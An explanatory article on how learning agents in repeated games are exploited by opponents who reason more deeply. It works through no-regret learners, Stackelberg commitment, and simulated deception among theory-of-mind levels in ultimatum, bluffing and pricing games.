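# How learning agents are exploited by more sophisticated opponents, and how they can defend themselves

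## What does it mean for a learning agent to be exploited?

In game theory and machine learning, a learning agent adjusts its play, or its beliefs about the other player, based on what it observes. Learning helps when the other player makes consistent mistakes. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) gives the example of a poker player who always folds. Anyone who notices this can raise every hand and win far more than by playing safe. But learning also gives the opponent some control over what the agent does next. An opponent who understands how the agent learns can choose moves that shift its play or beliefs, and then take advantage of the change.

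The usual name for this danger is the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem, which later researchers trace to Tuomas Sandholm's *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007). As Ganzfried and Sandholm describe it, an opponent plays one strategy for several rounds to trick the player who is modelling it, then exploits the strategy that player adopts in response. Sandholm also urged researchers to treat learning as strategic in many, if not most, settings where the players do not share a goal. Below, the learner is the player who adjusts, and the exploiter is the opponent who models how the learner learns and plans around it. Theory papers often call the exploiter the optimizer.

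### Games, best responses and commitment

In a repeated game, the same players play a small game, called the stage game, many times and add up or average their payoffs. Matching pennies is a standard example. The learner and the exploiter each show heads or tails at the same time. The learner wins 1 if the coins match, and the exploiter wins 1 if they differ. Each cell gives the learner's payoff first.

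| | Exploiter: heads | Exploiter: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Learner: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Learner: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A player's best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. If the exploiter always shows heads, the learner's best response is heads. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. No pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium here, since whoever is losing would switch. In the only equilibrium, both players toss a fair coin to choose their move. This is a mixed strategy, which picks among moves at random with set probabilities.

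Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's security value is the highest average payoff it can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The learner's security value is 0, and it can guarantee this only by showing heads and tails with equal probability. A learner who shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 a round to an opponent who always shows tails.

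In a mixed-motive game the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, use this one, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives Row a higher payoff than Up whatever Column does. A column player who expects Down replies Left, and this pair is the Nash equilibrium, with payoffs of 2 to Row and 1 to Column. But if Row plays Up every round, an attentive column player learns to reply Right, and the payoffs rise to 3 and 2. Row gets one unit less each round than Down would give against the same reply, but gains more than that because Column has learned to play Right. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning cannot be separated from teaching when there are several learners.

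This teacher did the pupil a favour, but Row can do better still. The Stackelberg value is what a player earns by committing publicly to its best fixed strategy, possibly a random one, while the other player best-responds. Say Row commits to Up with probability p. Left then earns Column 1 − p on average and Right earns 2p, so Right is a best response as soon as p reaches 1/3. Row wants p no higher than that, because once Column is on Right, each Down pays 4 and each Up only 3. At p = 1/3 Row averages 11/3, about 3.67, and Column gets 2/3, which is less than the 1 it had in equilibrium. (Column is indifferent at exactly 1/3, so a real Row player would add a sliver to p.)

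*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares an exploiter's payoff to the Stackelberg value, which is the most a player can get by committing to a strategy and letting the opponent best-respond to it. In a zero-sum game, this value equals the equilibrium payoff, so announcing a strategy in matching pennies, for example, gives a player no advantage.

### A learner that loses every round

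The simplest learning rule, called "follow the leader", is to play whichever action would have earned the most in total if the learner had played it in every past round. In matching pennies, this means showing whichever side the exploiter has shown more often. Suppose the learner breaks ties in favour of heads, and the exploiter knows both the rule and the tie-break.

| Round | Record of heads | Record of tails | Learner shows | Exploiter shows | Learner's payoff |
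|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | tails | heads | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | heads | tails | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | tails | heads | −1 |

In round 1, heads and tails have equal records, so the learner shows heads. The exploiter predicts this and shows tails. Tails now has the better record, so the learner switches to it, and the exploiter shows heads. The records are then equal again, and the cycle repeats until the game ends. Because the exploiter's moves split evenly between heads and tails, a learner who believes it is facing a fair coin keeps losing without seeing any frequencies that contradict its belief.

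Regret measures this failure as the difference between what the best single action would have earned if played in every round and what the learner actually earned. After 100 rounds, the learner has earned −100 and always playing heads would have earned 0, so its regret is 100, or 1 per round, and the regret per round never shrinks. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round falls toward zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does.

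Changing how follow the leader breaks ties would not help, and neither would switching to a cleverer deterministic rule. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof. An adversary who knows a deterministic rule can compute the learner's next action, then give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner earns nothing. But the learner must have chosen some action in at most half the rounds, and playing that action throughout would have earned 1 in at least half of them, so regret per round is at least 1/2. Follow the leader is optimal when payoffs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but an exploiter chooses payoffs in response to what the learner is about to do.

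The exploiter needs surprisingly little information. In *Winning Without Observing Payoffs*, Blum and Dutz (2024) consider an exploiter who sees the opponent's moves but not the payoffs, and doesn't know which actions beat which. The games are symmetric and zero-sum, and every action beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. One opponent they consider always plays an action that would have beaten the exploiter's last move. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploiter plays each of the three actions once, then any fourth move. The opponent's replies show which action beats each of the three. From round five on, the exploiter can predict the opponent's next move and play the action that beats it, so it wins every round. Blum and Dutz show that the exploiter can also beat follow-the-leader in nearly every round.

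Randomising removes this weakness because an opponent who knows the learner's rule still doesn't know its next move. A learner that tosses a fair coin each round averages 0 against any opponent, but it learns nothing. It averages 0 even against a player who always shows heads, when an attentive player would earn 1 a round. Exponential weights, a standard no-regret rule, also randomises but favours actions with higher past payoffs. The learner picks each action with probability proportional to (1 + ε) raised to that action's total payoff so far, where ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

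Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, ε is 0.1, and the learner faces the same alternating exploiter. When the records are level, the learner shows each side half the time. When tails is one win ahead, the weights are 1.1 to 1, so the learner shows tails with probability 0.524. The exploiter now wins about 51% of the rounds instead of all of them, because it knows these probabilities but can't see which side the learner will show. If ε is tuned to the length of the game, Hartline bounds expected regret per round at 2√(ln k / n), with k actions and n rounds. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.017. Whatever the opponent does, either heads every round or tails every round would have won at least half the rounds, so the tuned learner can expect to win at least 48.3% of them.

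### Kinds of learner and kinds of advantage

Exponential weights belongs to the family of regret minimisers. Their guarantee has a gap, though. Regret compares the learner with a fixed action against the moves the opponent actually made, and leaves out how the opponent would have reacted to different play. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Whatever the other player did in a given round, defecting would have earned one more. As Shoham and colleagues point out, low regret therefore dictates constant defection. Against an opponent who copies the learner's last move, that brings in 1 a round when 2 was available. (Swap regret, a stricter standard, compares the learner with one who had replaced each action, wherever it occurred, with a fixed alternative.)

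Gradient learners change their probabilities in small steps toward whichever action currently has the highest payoff. Some years before Sandholm's article, Chang and Kaelbling, in *Playing is believing*, built an exploiter for one such learner, a "policy hill climber", in matching pennies. When the learner, which wins if the coins match, almost always shows tails, the exploiter switches at once to heads and wins. The learner shifts toward heads step by step, and the exploiter comes out ahead until the learner reaches even odds. Past that point the exploiter is losing, but it moves only gradually toward an even mix, so the learner keeps shifting until it shows heads every time, and the exploiter then jumps to tails.

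If the learner's probability takes one unit of time to sweep from 0 to 1, the exploiter gains 1/4 during the winning stretch and loses 1/12 during the losing stretch. This gives an average gain of 1/6 per round when the exploiter knows the learner's policy and step size exactly. In the experiment, it had to estimate both from the last 5,000 moves, and it gained 0.08 per round, compared with 0 under equilibrium play. The learner randomised its moves, but the exploiter could still predict how the learner's probability would drift, so randomising alone does not prevent exploitation.

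A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each kind of opponent it considers possible and updates these probabilities after each move. It can go wrong when the real opponent is not one of those kinds. Shoham and colleagues describe a rock-paper-scissors learner that considers two possibilities: the opponent randomises evenly from the start, or it plays rock some number of times and then randomises evenly. After the first paper or scissors, the learner assigns probability 1 to even randomising from then on. Even randomising can produce any sequence, so no later move can lower that probability. Every action is a best response to an even randomiser, so the learner may settle on rock. If it does, an opponent who always plays paper wins every remaining round.

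The last case is a frozen policy, an agent that was trained before deployment and no longer adapts during play. An exploiter can't teach it anything new, but can probe it as often as it likes for a mistake that the agent will keep making. A policy's exploitability is how far below the security value a best-responding opponent can push its payoff.

Exploiters can be more sophisticated than their victims in different ways. Against follow the leader, the exploiter knew the victim's learning rule. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "white-box" manipulation, in which the deceiver knows or tampers with the victim's decision process, from "black-box" manipulation, in which the deceiver learns by trial and error how the victim responds to different inputs.

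An exploiter can also gain an advantage by planning further ahead than its opponent. Row's choice of Up and the losing stretches of the hill climber's opponent both look foolish if only the current round counts. The exploiter may also have a deeper model of its opponent, one that includes the opponent's beliefs about the exploiter. The number of such levels an agent can represent is its depth of mentalising. Memory does not make up for a shallow model. Chang and Kaelbling note that an agent with a perfect record of the game, if it believes its opponent has no memory, will use the record only to estimate a fixed strategy and respond to that.

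### Three yardsticks for loss

How much a learner has lost depends on the baseline. One baseline is the security value, the most the learner could have guaranteed itself. Another is its payoff at a Nash equilibrium. Alon and colleagues use a third, the reward that a deeper reasoner would have earned in the learner's place. They take the opponent's behaviour in a round as given and subtract the expected reward of an agent that can see through the deception from the deceived agent's expected reward.

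The measures of exploitation give different results in the games above. The table compares the follow-the-leader player in matching pennies with a column player who faces Row's best commitment.

| | Actual payoff per round | Security value | Equilibrium payoff | Deeper reasoner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the leader, matching pennies | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Column player, Row plays Up 1/3 of the time | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

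In matching pennies, as in every zero-sum game, the security value equals the equilibrium payoff, and the learner falls short of both by 1. It falls 2 short of the +1 that the deeper reasoner would earn by predicting the alternation and matching it every time. That +1 is somewhat hypothetical, because an exploiter facing such a player would stop alternating. The learner also cannot compute it, so Alon and colleagues approximate the loss by the gap between the reward the learner receives and the reward its false beliefs led it to expect.

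The column player loses only by comparison with equilibrium, where it would earn 1/3 more a round. It gets 2/3, exactly what it could guarantee itself by playing Left two-thirds of the time, so by the security measure Row has taken nothing from it. It also has no false beliefs about Row and could not improve on its reply, so a deeper reasoner facing the same moves would do no better.

Even that comparison needs care, because a mixed-motive game can have several equilibria. In the version of Hawk-Dove that Chang and Kaelbling use, two hawks get 0 each, two doves get 2 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets 1. Either player may be the hawk in equilibrium. A learner stuck as the dove earns 1, which is both its security value and an equilibrium payoff, while the opponent earns 3. Calling this exploitation requires some idea of a fair share. *Balancing Adaptability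 and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) defines an algorithm as non-exploitable if the opponent has no incentive to play in a way that keeps the algorithm from earning more than some "fair" value.

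## How does a deeper reasoner deceive a shallower one?

An exploiter can deliberately mislead a Bayesian learner only if it can predict what the learner will conclude from each move. This requires a model of the learner that includes the learner's beliefs about the exploiter.

### Models inside models

The usual framework for this kind of reasoning is the interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or interactive POMDP, which *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) describes in detail. An ordinary POMDP has one agent, which cannot see the full state of its environment. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and chooses actions by considering their possible future effects.

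An ordinary POMDP models other agents only as noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the drawback with a game in which one door hides a prize with a payoff of 10 and the other hides a tiger with a payoff of −100. Listening for a growl has a payoff of −1, and the growl points to the wrong door 15% of the time. Earlier growls become less informative if someone else may be opening doors too. A player who treats that person as a fixed source of noise never learns how they tend to act.

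An interactive POMDP makes the other agent part of the state. The player assigns probabilities to states of the environment and to possible models of the other agent, some of which include that agent's own beliefs. In the version Alon and colleagues use, each model is a "type" that combines a fixed persona (the agent's preferences and abilities) with beliefs that change.

The nesting has to start somewhere. A DoM(−1) player has no model of its opponent and simply reacts. A DoM(0) player assumes that it faces a DoM(−1) player and tries to infer which kind. A DoM(1) player assumes that it faces a DoM(0) player and keeps track of that player's beliefs. Each further level assumes an opponent exactly one level below. (Other versions of the cognitive hierarchy let a player expect a mixture of all the lower levels.)

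The DoM(0) player learns by Bayes' rule:

P(type | history, new move) ∝ P(new move | type) × P(type | history)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The player calculates the right-hand side for every type and rescales the results so they add to 1. A type gains probability when it was more likely than the others to make the observed move.

A DoM(1) player has to follow two things, the opponent's persona and the opponent's current belief:

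P(persona, new belief | history, new move) ∝ P(new move | persona, old belief) × P(new belief | old belief, own last move) × P(persona, old belief | history)

The middle factor is what makes deception possible. It describes how the DoM(1) player's own move changes what the opponent believes. The player can therefore try out a move in its head, see what the opponent would conclude from it, and predict the reply. It values a policy by

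V(belief) = expected value of [payoff now + γ × V(next belief)]

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count. A move affects this value in two ways. It changes the payoff in the current round, and it changes the learner's belief, which changes the learner's later play and so the exploiter's later payoffs. When the second effect is large enough, a move that loses money now is worth making. Alon and colleagues treat this as a form of opponent shaping, the practice of choosing actions for their effect on what the other agent will learn.

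### Passing as a random sender

In the February 2026 journal version of their article, Alon and colleagues first simulate these players without any defence. One of their two games is a 12-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender gets 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing.

The receiver is a DoM(0) player who considers three kinds of sender. One picks its offers uniformly at random from the 11 possible offers. The other two are selfish and value only what they keep above a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, so they profit only from offers below 0.9 or 0.5, respectively. The selfish senders tend to open near zero. They offer more after a refusal, and they don't go above an offer the receiver has already accepted.

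The receiver handles all three well. It recognizes a threshold sender by its tiny first offer, then refuses until the offers stop rising or too few rounds remain to earn back what it is giving up. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing because the next offer doesn't depend on the reply, so the best policy is to accept everything, which earns 0.5 a round on average.

A DoM(1) sender can simulate both of these responses and much prefers the second, so it opens with a fairly high offer. Suppose a threshold sender would open at 0.5 once in 100 games, and a random sender once in 11. If the receiver initially gives each possible sender a probability of 1/3, that offer raises the probability of the random sender to about 82%. The DoM(1) sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them.

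Alon and colleagues say the receiver stays passive because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so no sequence looks out of character. This is correct but incomplete, because Bayes' rule compares how likely each type of sender is to make the offers. Threshold senders make low offers more often than a random sender does, so each low offer should shift some probability back to them. To keep the receiver deceived, the first offer has to be surprising enough for a threshold sender to outweigh these shifts, or a later offer has to break the threshold senders' pattern, for example by rising after an acceptance. The simulated sender succeeded, and the receiver rated the random sender as the most probable type in all 12 rounds.

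On average, the deceiver keeps 40% more than the receiver expects when its threshold is 0.1, and 70% more when its threshold is 0.5. A receiver who is sure that it faces a random sender expects an even split over time. If the percentages are measured against that split, the deceiver keeps roughly 0.70 to 0.85 a round and the receiver gets 0.15 to 0.30.

The receiver earns more than its security value, which is 0 because a sender can offer nothing in every round. But it earns less than it expected, and less than a deeper reasoner could have earned by refusing the low offers.

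The disguise also works only if the receiver considers a random sender possible. Alon and colleagues argue that deception would still occur without that type, as long as the receiver considered some other type that it treats better than the deceiver's true type. The receiver knew exactly which DoM(−1) senders existed, and it went wrong only because its opponent was not a DoM(−1) sender.

### The wrong column

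The second game is zero-sum, and one player has private information. The game uses one of two payoff matrices, G1 or G2, chosen at random and kept for 12 rounds. The row player chooses top or bottom while the column player chooses left, middle or right. The matrix entries are the row player's payoffs, and the column player gets the negative.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
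| G1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| G2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| G2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player knows the matrix in half of the games, and the column player never does. Neither sees any payoffs until the end, so the column player can learn about the matrix only from the row player's moves. It wants to be on middle in G1 and on left in G2, where it loses nothing. (The article's text at one point gives these same columns as the costly ones, which contradicts its own matrices.)

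A naive, informed row player assumes that the column player chooses at random. In G1 it values top at (4 + 0 + 2)/3 = 2 and bottom at (4 + 0 − 2)/3 = 2/3, so it plays top. In G2 it plays bottom for the same reason. All the simulated players make occasional random errors, choosing each action with probability proportional to e raised to ten times its value. A naive player in G1 is therefore more than 600,000 times as likely to play top as bottom. Its choice of row reveals the matrix almost at once, and a DoM(0) column player switches to the column where it loses nothing.

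A DoM(1) row player uses this inference against the column player. In G1, it opens with bottom, as a naive player would in G2. The column player concludes that the matrix is G2 and moves to left, where it would lose nothing in G2 but loses 4 points a round in G1. After the 12 rounds, the row player is about 7 points ahead of the column player on average.

A simple account of the play reproduces this figure. Before the column player has seen any move, right is its safest choice, with an expected loss of 1 against naive row players, compared with 2 for left or middle. If the deceiver opens with bottom in G1 and the column player plays right, the deceiver loses 2 and falls 4 points behind. If the column player then plays left in the other eleven rounds, the deceiver gains 8 points on it in each. The average gap per round is then (−4 + 11 × 8)/12 = 7.

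Part of this gap comes from private information, which would make even a perfect reasoner lose some points. Suppose an informed row player picks one row and keeps to it, choosing top with probability 3/4 in G1 and 1/4 in G2. A column player who sees top then gives G1 a probability of 3/4, and expects to lose 3 on left, 1 on middle and 1 on right. Seeing bottom leads to the mirror image of these numbers. The row player can therefore secure at least 1 a round against any column player, which makes a gap of 2. The rest of the 7 points depends on the column player's belief that nobody would bluff.

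A DoM(2) column player expects a bluff, so it takes bottom as a sign that the game is G1 and chooses right, which makes the row player lose 2 for playing bottom. The DoM(1) row player cannot model an opponent that recognises its bluff. It attributes the unexpected choices to random error, continues to think that the column player holds the false belief, and keeps losing. The table gives the payoffs in G1 once play has settled.

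| Row player | Column player | Row played | Column chosen | Row player's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoM(−1), honest | DoM(0) | top | middle | 0 |
| DoM(1), bluffing | DoM(0) | bottom | left | 4 |
| DoM(1), bluffing | DoM(2) | bottom | right | −2 |

The bluff is risky because Bottom is the worse row in G1 whenever the column player chooses the right column. The deceiver plays Bottom only because it is sure how the column player will reply.

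### Does logic rule out modelling a deeper opponent?

In these simulations, the victim cannot recognize a deeper reasoner because the model gives a DoM(k) player hypotheses only about DoM(k−1) opponents. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The receiver in the ultimatum game starts with no hypothesis of a scheming sender, so no sequence of offers could lead it to consider one.

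Alon and colleagues go further and argue that shallow players are "doomed" to manipulation, because a player who modelled someone deeper would have to model itself from the outside, which would violate logical principles about self-reference. They call a policy deceptive only if it meets four conditions: the deceiver reasons more deeply than the victim, the policy benefits the deceiver, it installs a false belief in the victim, and that belief leads the victim to act against its own interest. Every deceiver in the simulations is therefore deeper than its victim by definition.

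The original framework gives limited support to the logical argument. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow beliefs to be nested infinitely, and they introduce finite nesting as an approximation because a computer cannot solve the infinite version exactly. They also allow models of the opponent that contain no beliefs. Such a model can be any computable rule that turns a history of observations into probabilities over actions.

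"Open high, then cut the offers" is a rule of this kind. The receiver could add it to its list as a fourth sender and would then recognise the trick after a few rounds. It would still be a DoM(0) player, because it would have no account of the thinking behind the rule. So a shallow player can represent a deeper player's behaviour, at least in a particular case, even if it cannot represent the reasons for it.

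A DoM(1) sender who knows about the fourth entry on the receiver's list will look for a different disguise, and the receiver will need a fifth entry. A complete list would have to include the best reply to a receiver with exactly that list, so the list and the receiver's behaviour would depend on each other. This kind of self-reference can have a consistent solution, as the Nash equilibrium of matching pennies shows. But as Alon and colleagues note, the usual justification for equilibrium play assumes common knowledge, which means endlessly nested beliefs, and a player with a fixed depth of reasoning doesn't have those.

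A player with a fixed depth of reasoning cannot rely on its list of possible opponent types for protection against an opponent who knows that depth and can reason one level further. It may still notice that none of those types fits what it sees, and Alon and colleagues base their proposed defence on detecting this mismatch.

### Hiding a preference from a seller

An earlier study, *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), examines higher levels of the hierarchy by simulating a buyer and a seller who meet once. The buyer first walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, and the distance walked is subtracted from the buyer's payoff. The seller sees the choice and the distances, but not how much the buyer likes each fruit. The seller then sets prices for both, and the buyer buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add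 up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

A naive DoM(−1) buyer picks the fruit with the higher value after subtracting the walking distance. If the apple is 8 away and the orange is 2 away, it picks the apple only if it values the apple at more than 8. A DoM(0) seller works this out and charges just under 8.

A DoM(1) buyer plans around this pricing. Suppose the apple is 1 away, the orange is 9 away, and the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5. The buyer would gain 0.5 by walking to the orange and lose 0.5 by walking to the apple. But if the buyer chooses the orange, the seller infers that it is worth more than 9 to the buyer and prices it at about 9. If the buyer chooses the apple, the seller infers only that the apple is worth more than 1, and with no other information would price both fruits near 5. Choosing the apple therefore loses the buyer 1 point on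 the walk but saves about 4 on the orange.

When the apple is very close, the simulated buyer picks it whether or not it likes apples. The buyer also distorts its choices in less extreme cases. With the apple at a distance of 7, a naive buyer is more likely than not to choose it if it is worth more than 7, but the DoM(1) buyer's threshold is about 7.5. The seller then overestimates how much the buyer likes oranges and sells it the apple at a discount.

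A DoM(2) seller expects all this and is sceptical of the buyer's choice. When the apple is 1 away, the seller ignores the choice and prices the two fruits equally. As the apple gets farther away, bluffing takes a longer trip, so the seller gives the choice some weight, though its price rises more slowly than the distance. Once the apple is farther away than the orange, picking it is strong evidence that the buyer wants it, because a bluffing buyer would now tend to pick the orange.

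A sceptical seller avoids a false belief but doesn't recover what the buyer has hidden. When every buyer takes the nearby apple, the seller still has to guess which fruit this one prefers. Alon and colleagues use mutual information to measure how much a buyer's first choice reveals about its preferences. The DoM(1) buyer's first choice reveals much less than the naive buyer's, especially when one fruit is close.

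The DoM(3) buyer has little left to gain. It tries small ruses when the two fruits are about equally far away, but otherwise plays much like the DoM(1) buyer. If it played differently, the suspicious DoM(2) seller would charge it heavily for the fruit it prefers. Alon and colleagues conclude that the benefits of deeper reasoning level off, at least in games like this one. They add that the result depends on how cautiously the seller sets prices.

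### When extra depth pays

The benefit of deeper reasoning also levels off in games without private preferences. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) set simulated agents with different depths of reasoning against each other in four zero-sum games. A first-order agent attributes beliefs and goals to its opponent, and a second-order agent also considers what the opponent attributes to it. In all four games, first-order and second-order agents clearly beat shallower opponents, but third-order reasoning added comparatively little.

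De Weerd and colleagues found the same pattern in four games. Rock-paper-scissors alone might have been too small a test, because its chain of best replies runs from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, so a few more steps of reasoning return to an action already considered. They therefore included a version with five actions in which each action still loses to exactly one other. In another five-action version, each action loses to two others, so it is harder to infer an opponent's reasoning from its move. The fourth game was a bidding contest over five rounds, in which each player can use each of five tokens only once and has to plan ahead.

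Deeper reasoning also helped when agents had something to gain from each other. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) found that first-order reasoning helped agents make better trades in a simulation, and second-order reasoning improved their trades further, with diminishing returns above the second order.

In the four 2013 games, deeper reasoning helps only against predictable opponents. A player who chooses at random averages zero against anyone in these games, as in matching pennies. De Weerd and colleagues report that random play got only an average score in a rock-paper-scissors programming competition. The winning program in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponent's moves and allowed for the possibility that its opponent was doing the same.

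Each extra level of reasoning takes much more computation. The buyer-seller study estimates that a player at level k who considers M possible models of its opponent has to solve M to the power k planning problems. With three models, that is 3 problems at the first level, 9 at the second and 27 at the third, and each may be hard to solve. If most of the gain comes from the first two levels, a fourth is hardly worth computing.

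Reasoning too deeply can also hurt an agent. In the simulations in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, some overly cautious agents come to believe that an honest partner is trying to trick them, and earn less as a result.

In the row and column game, suppose the matrix is G1 and the row player is naive, so it honestly plays top. A DoM(2) column player assumes that it faces a bluffer, who would play top in G2. It therefore chooses right, expecting to win 2, and loses 2 in every round. A DoM(0) column player would have taken the move at face value, chosen middle and lost nothing. In a strict hierarchy like this one, a player does best when it is exactly one level above its opponent, and can do worse when it is three levels above.

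## How much can an opponent take from a learner that keeps its regret low?

The deceived players in the last section worked from a list of possible opponents that left out the real one. A no-regret learner uses no such list, and its regret stays low whatever the opponent does. But an exploiter who knows the learner's payoffs can compute the running scores the learner keeps for its actions, use them to predict roughly what the learner will do next, and choose moves that change what the learner does.

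### What the exploiter can always secure

Deng and colleagues prove that an exploiter who knows both players' payoffs can earn an average payoff as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, if the game is long enough. It can do this without deception by playing its best commitment, with one small adjustment, in every round, because the learner comes to best-respond.

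The adjustment breaks ties, as Row would by slightly raising its probability of playing Up in the first section's Up-Down game. The exploiter shifts a little probability toward moves that favour the reply it wants, so that any other reply lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount d per round. This works if the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats. If the learner's total regret after T rounds is R, it can have chosen other replies in at most R/d rounds on average. A no-regret learner's R grows more slowly than T, so the share of such rounds approaches zero as the game gets longer.

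In the Up-Down game, suppose Row plays Up with probability 0.35, slightly above its best commitment of 1/3. Right then earns Column 0.70 a round and Left earns 0.65, so d is 0.05. If Column uses exponential weights for a million rounds, Hartline's bound limits its regret to about 0.0033 a round, so it plays Left in at most 7% of rounds. Row therefore averages at least 3.5 a round, close to its Stackelberg value of 3.67.

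The exploiter cannot keep earning more than its Stackelberg value in a constant-sum game or against a learner with low swap regret. Deng and colleagues show that the same is true when the learner has only two actions. The possible swaps are then always playing the first action, always playing the second, or exchanging the two in every round. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so a learner with low regret also has low swap regret.

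### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Many standard no-regret rules are mean-based, which is the weakness the exploiter needs. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, call a learner mean-based if it almost never plays an action whose past record is clearly worse than that of the best action. Specifically, if an action's cumulative score is more than γT below the highest score, the learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds T grows. Exponential weights is mean-based, and so are common versions of EXP3 and follow-the-perturbed-leader. EXP3 is designed for learners who see only the payoff of the action they played, and follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest.

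Deng and colleagues use the following game to show how large the loss can be. The exploiter picks the row, and its payoff is listed first. They use a number that shrinks as the game gets longer instead of 0.1, but 0.1 makes the arithmetic easier.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter wants to reach the bottom right cell, where it earns 2, but it can't do so by committing to Bottom, because a learner who expects Bottom prefers Mid. Suppose instead that the exploiter commits to playing Bottom with probability q. On average, Left then earns the learner 0.1 − 1.1q, Mid earns 2q − 1, and Right earns 0.

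| Probability of Bottom | Learner's best reply | Exploiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/11 | Left | 0 |
| between 1/11 and 1/2 | Right | 4q − 2, which is below 0 |
| above 1/2 | Mid | −2 |

At exactly 1/2, Mid and Right tie, and the exploiter gets 0 if the learner chooses Right. No commitment earns more than 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Now suppose the exploiter plays Top for the first 500 rounds of a 1,000-round game and Bottom for the last 500. For simplicity, assume the learner always plays the action with the highest score.

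| Rounds | Exploiter | Learner | Exploiter earns | Learner earns | Final scores (Left, Mid, Right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

The exploiter earns 900, or 0.9 a round. It earns less than 1 a round because of the 0.1 in the table, and as that number shrinks, its total approaches T. A real mean-based learner may play either of two actions when their scores are close, which reduces the exploiter's earnings. Deng and colleagues prove that this loss becomes a negligible share of the total in a long enough game.

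The learner's total is 50 − 50 + 0 = 0. It could have guaranteed 0 by always playing Right, and it would also have received 0 if the exploiter had played its best commitment. So the exploiter's gain of 900 does not come at the learner's expense. The learner also has no regret, because over the whole game Right and Mid would each have earned 0 and Left −450.

A player who foresaw the schedule would have done better, though, earning 550 by choosing Left for 500 rounds and Mid for the next 500. There is also an equilibrium in which the exploiter plays Bottom and the learner plays Mid, which gives the learner 1 a round. The exploiter played Bottom in all 450 rounds when the learner played Right, so Mid would have earned 1 in each. Ordinary regret doesn't include this loss because it is calculated over all the rounds, and Mid's 500 bad rounds offset its 500 good ones. Swap regret is calculated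 separately for the rounds on Right, so it would count the 450 as a loss.

### Steering the scores

To find good schedules in general, Deng and colleagues treat the exploiter's task as a control problem, like steering a vehicle along a route. The learner's cumulative scores are the state. Each of the exploiter's moves changes the scores by known amounts, and the highest score determines the learner's reply. The exploiter plans a series of stages and earns on average

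t₁ × u(α₁, b₁) + t₂ × u(α₂, b₂) + …

where t is a stage's share of the game, α is the exploiter's mix of moves during it, b is the learner's leading action, and u is the exploiter's payoff. A new stage begins whenever the lead changes hands.

Only differences between scores matter, so the state in the three-column game can be written as a pair of numbers, Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right. Each time the exploiter plays Top, Left's lead rises by 0.1 and Mid's falls by 1. Each time it plays Bottom, Left's lead falls by 1 and Mid's rises by 1. The exploiter's plan moves the state from (0, 0) to (50, −500), then to (0, −450) and finally to (−450, 0).

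The trick needs a third action, Left. The exploiter earns 2 each time it plays Bottom while Right leads, but each Bottom also brings Mid one point closer to the lead, so the exploiter first has to push Mid down by playing Top. Without Left, the learner would play Right during this preparation, and the exploiter would lose 2 on each Top, which cancels the 2 it earns from a later Bottom. When Left leads during the preparation, the exploiter loses nothing by playing Top.

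The exploiter also needs to know roughly how long the game will last. If it kept playing Bottom after round 1,000, the learner would switch to Mid and the exploiter would lose 2 a round. It could keep its 900 by alternating Top and Bottom, but would earn nothing more on average.

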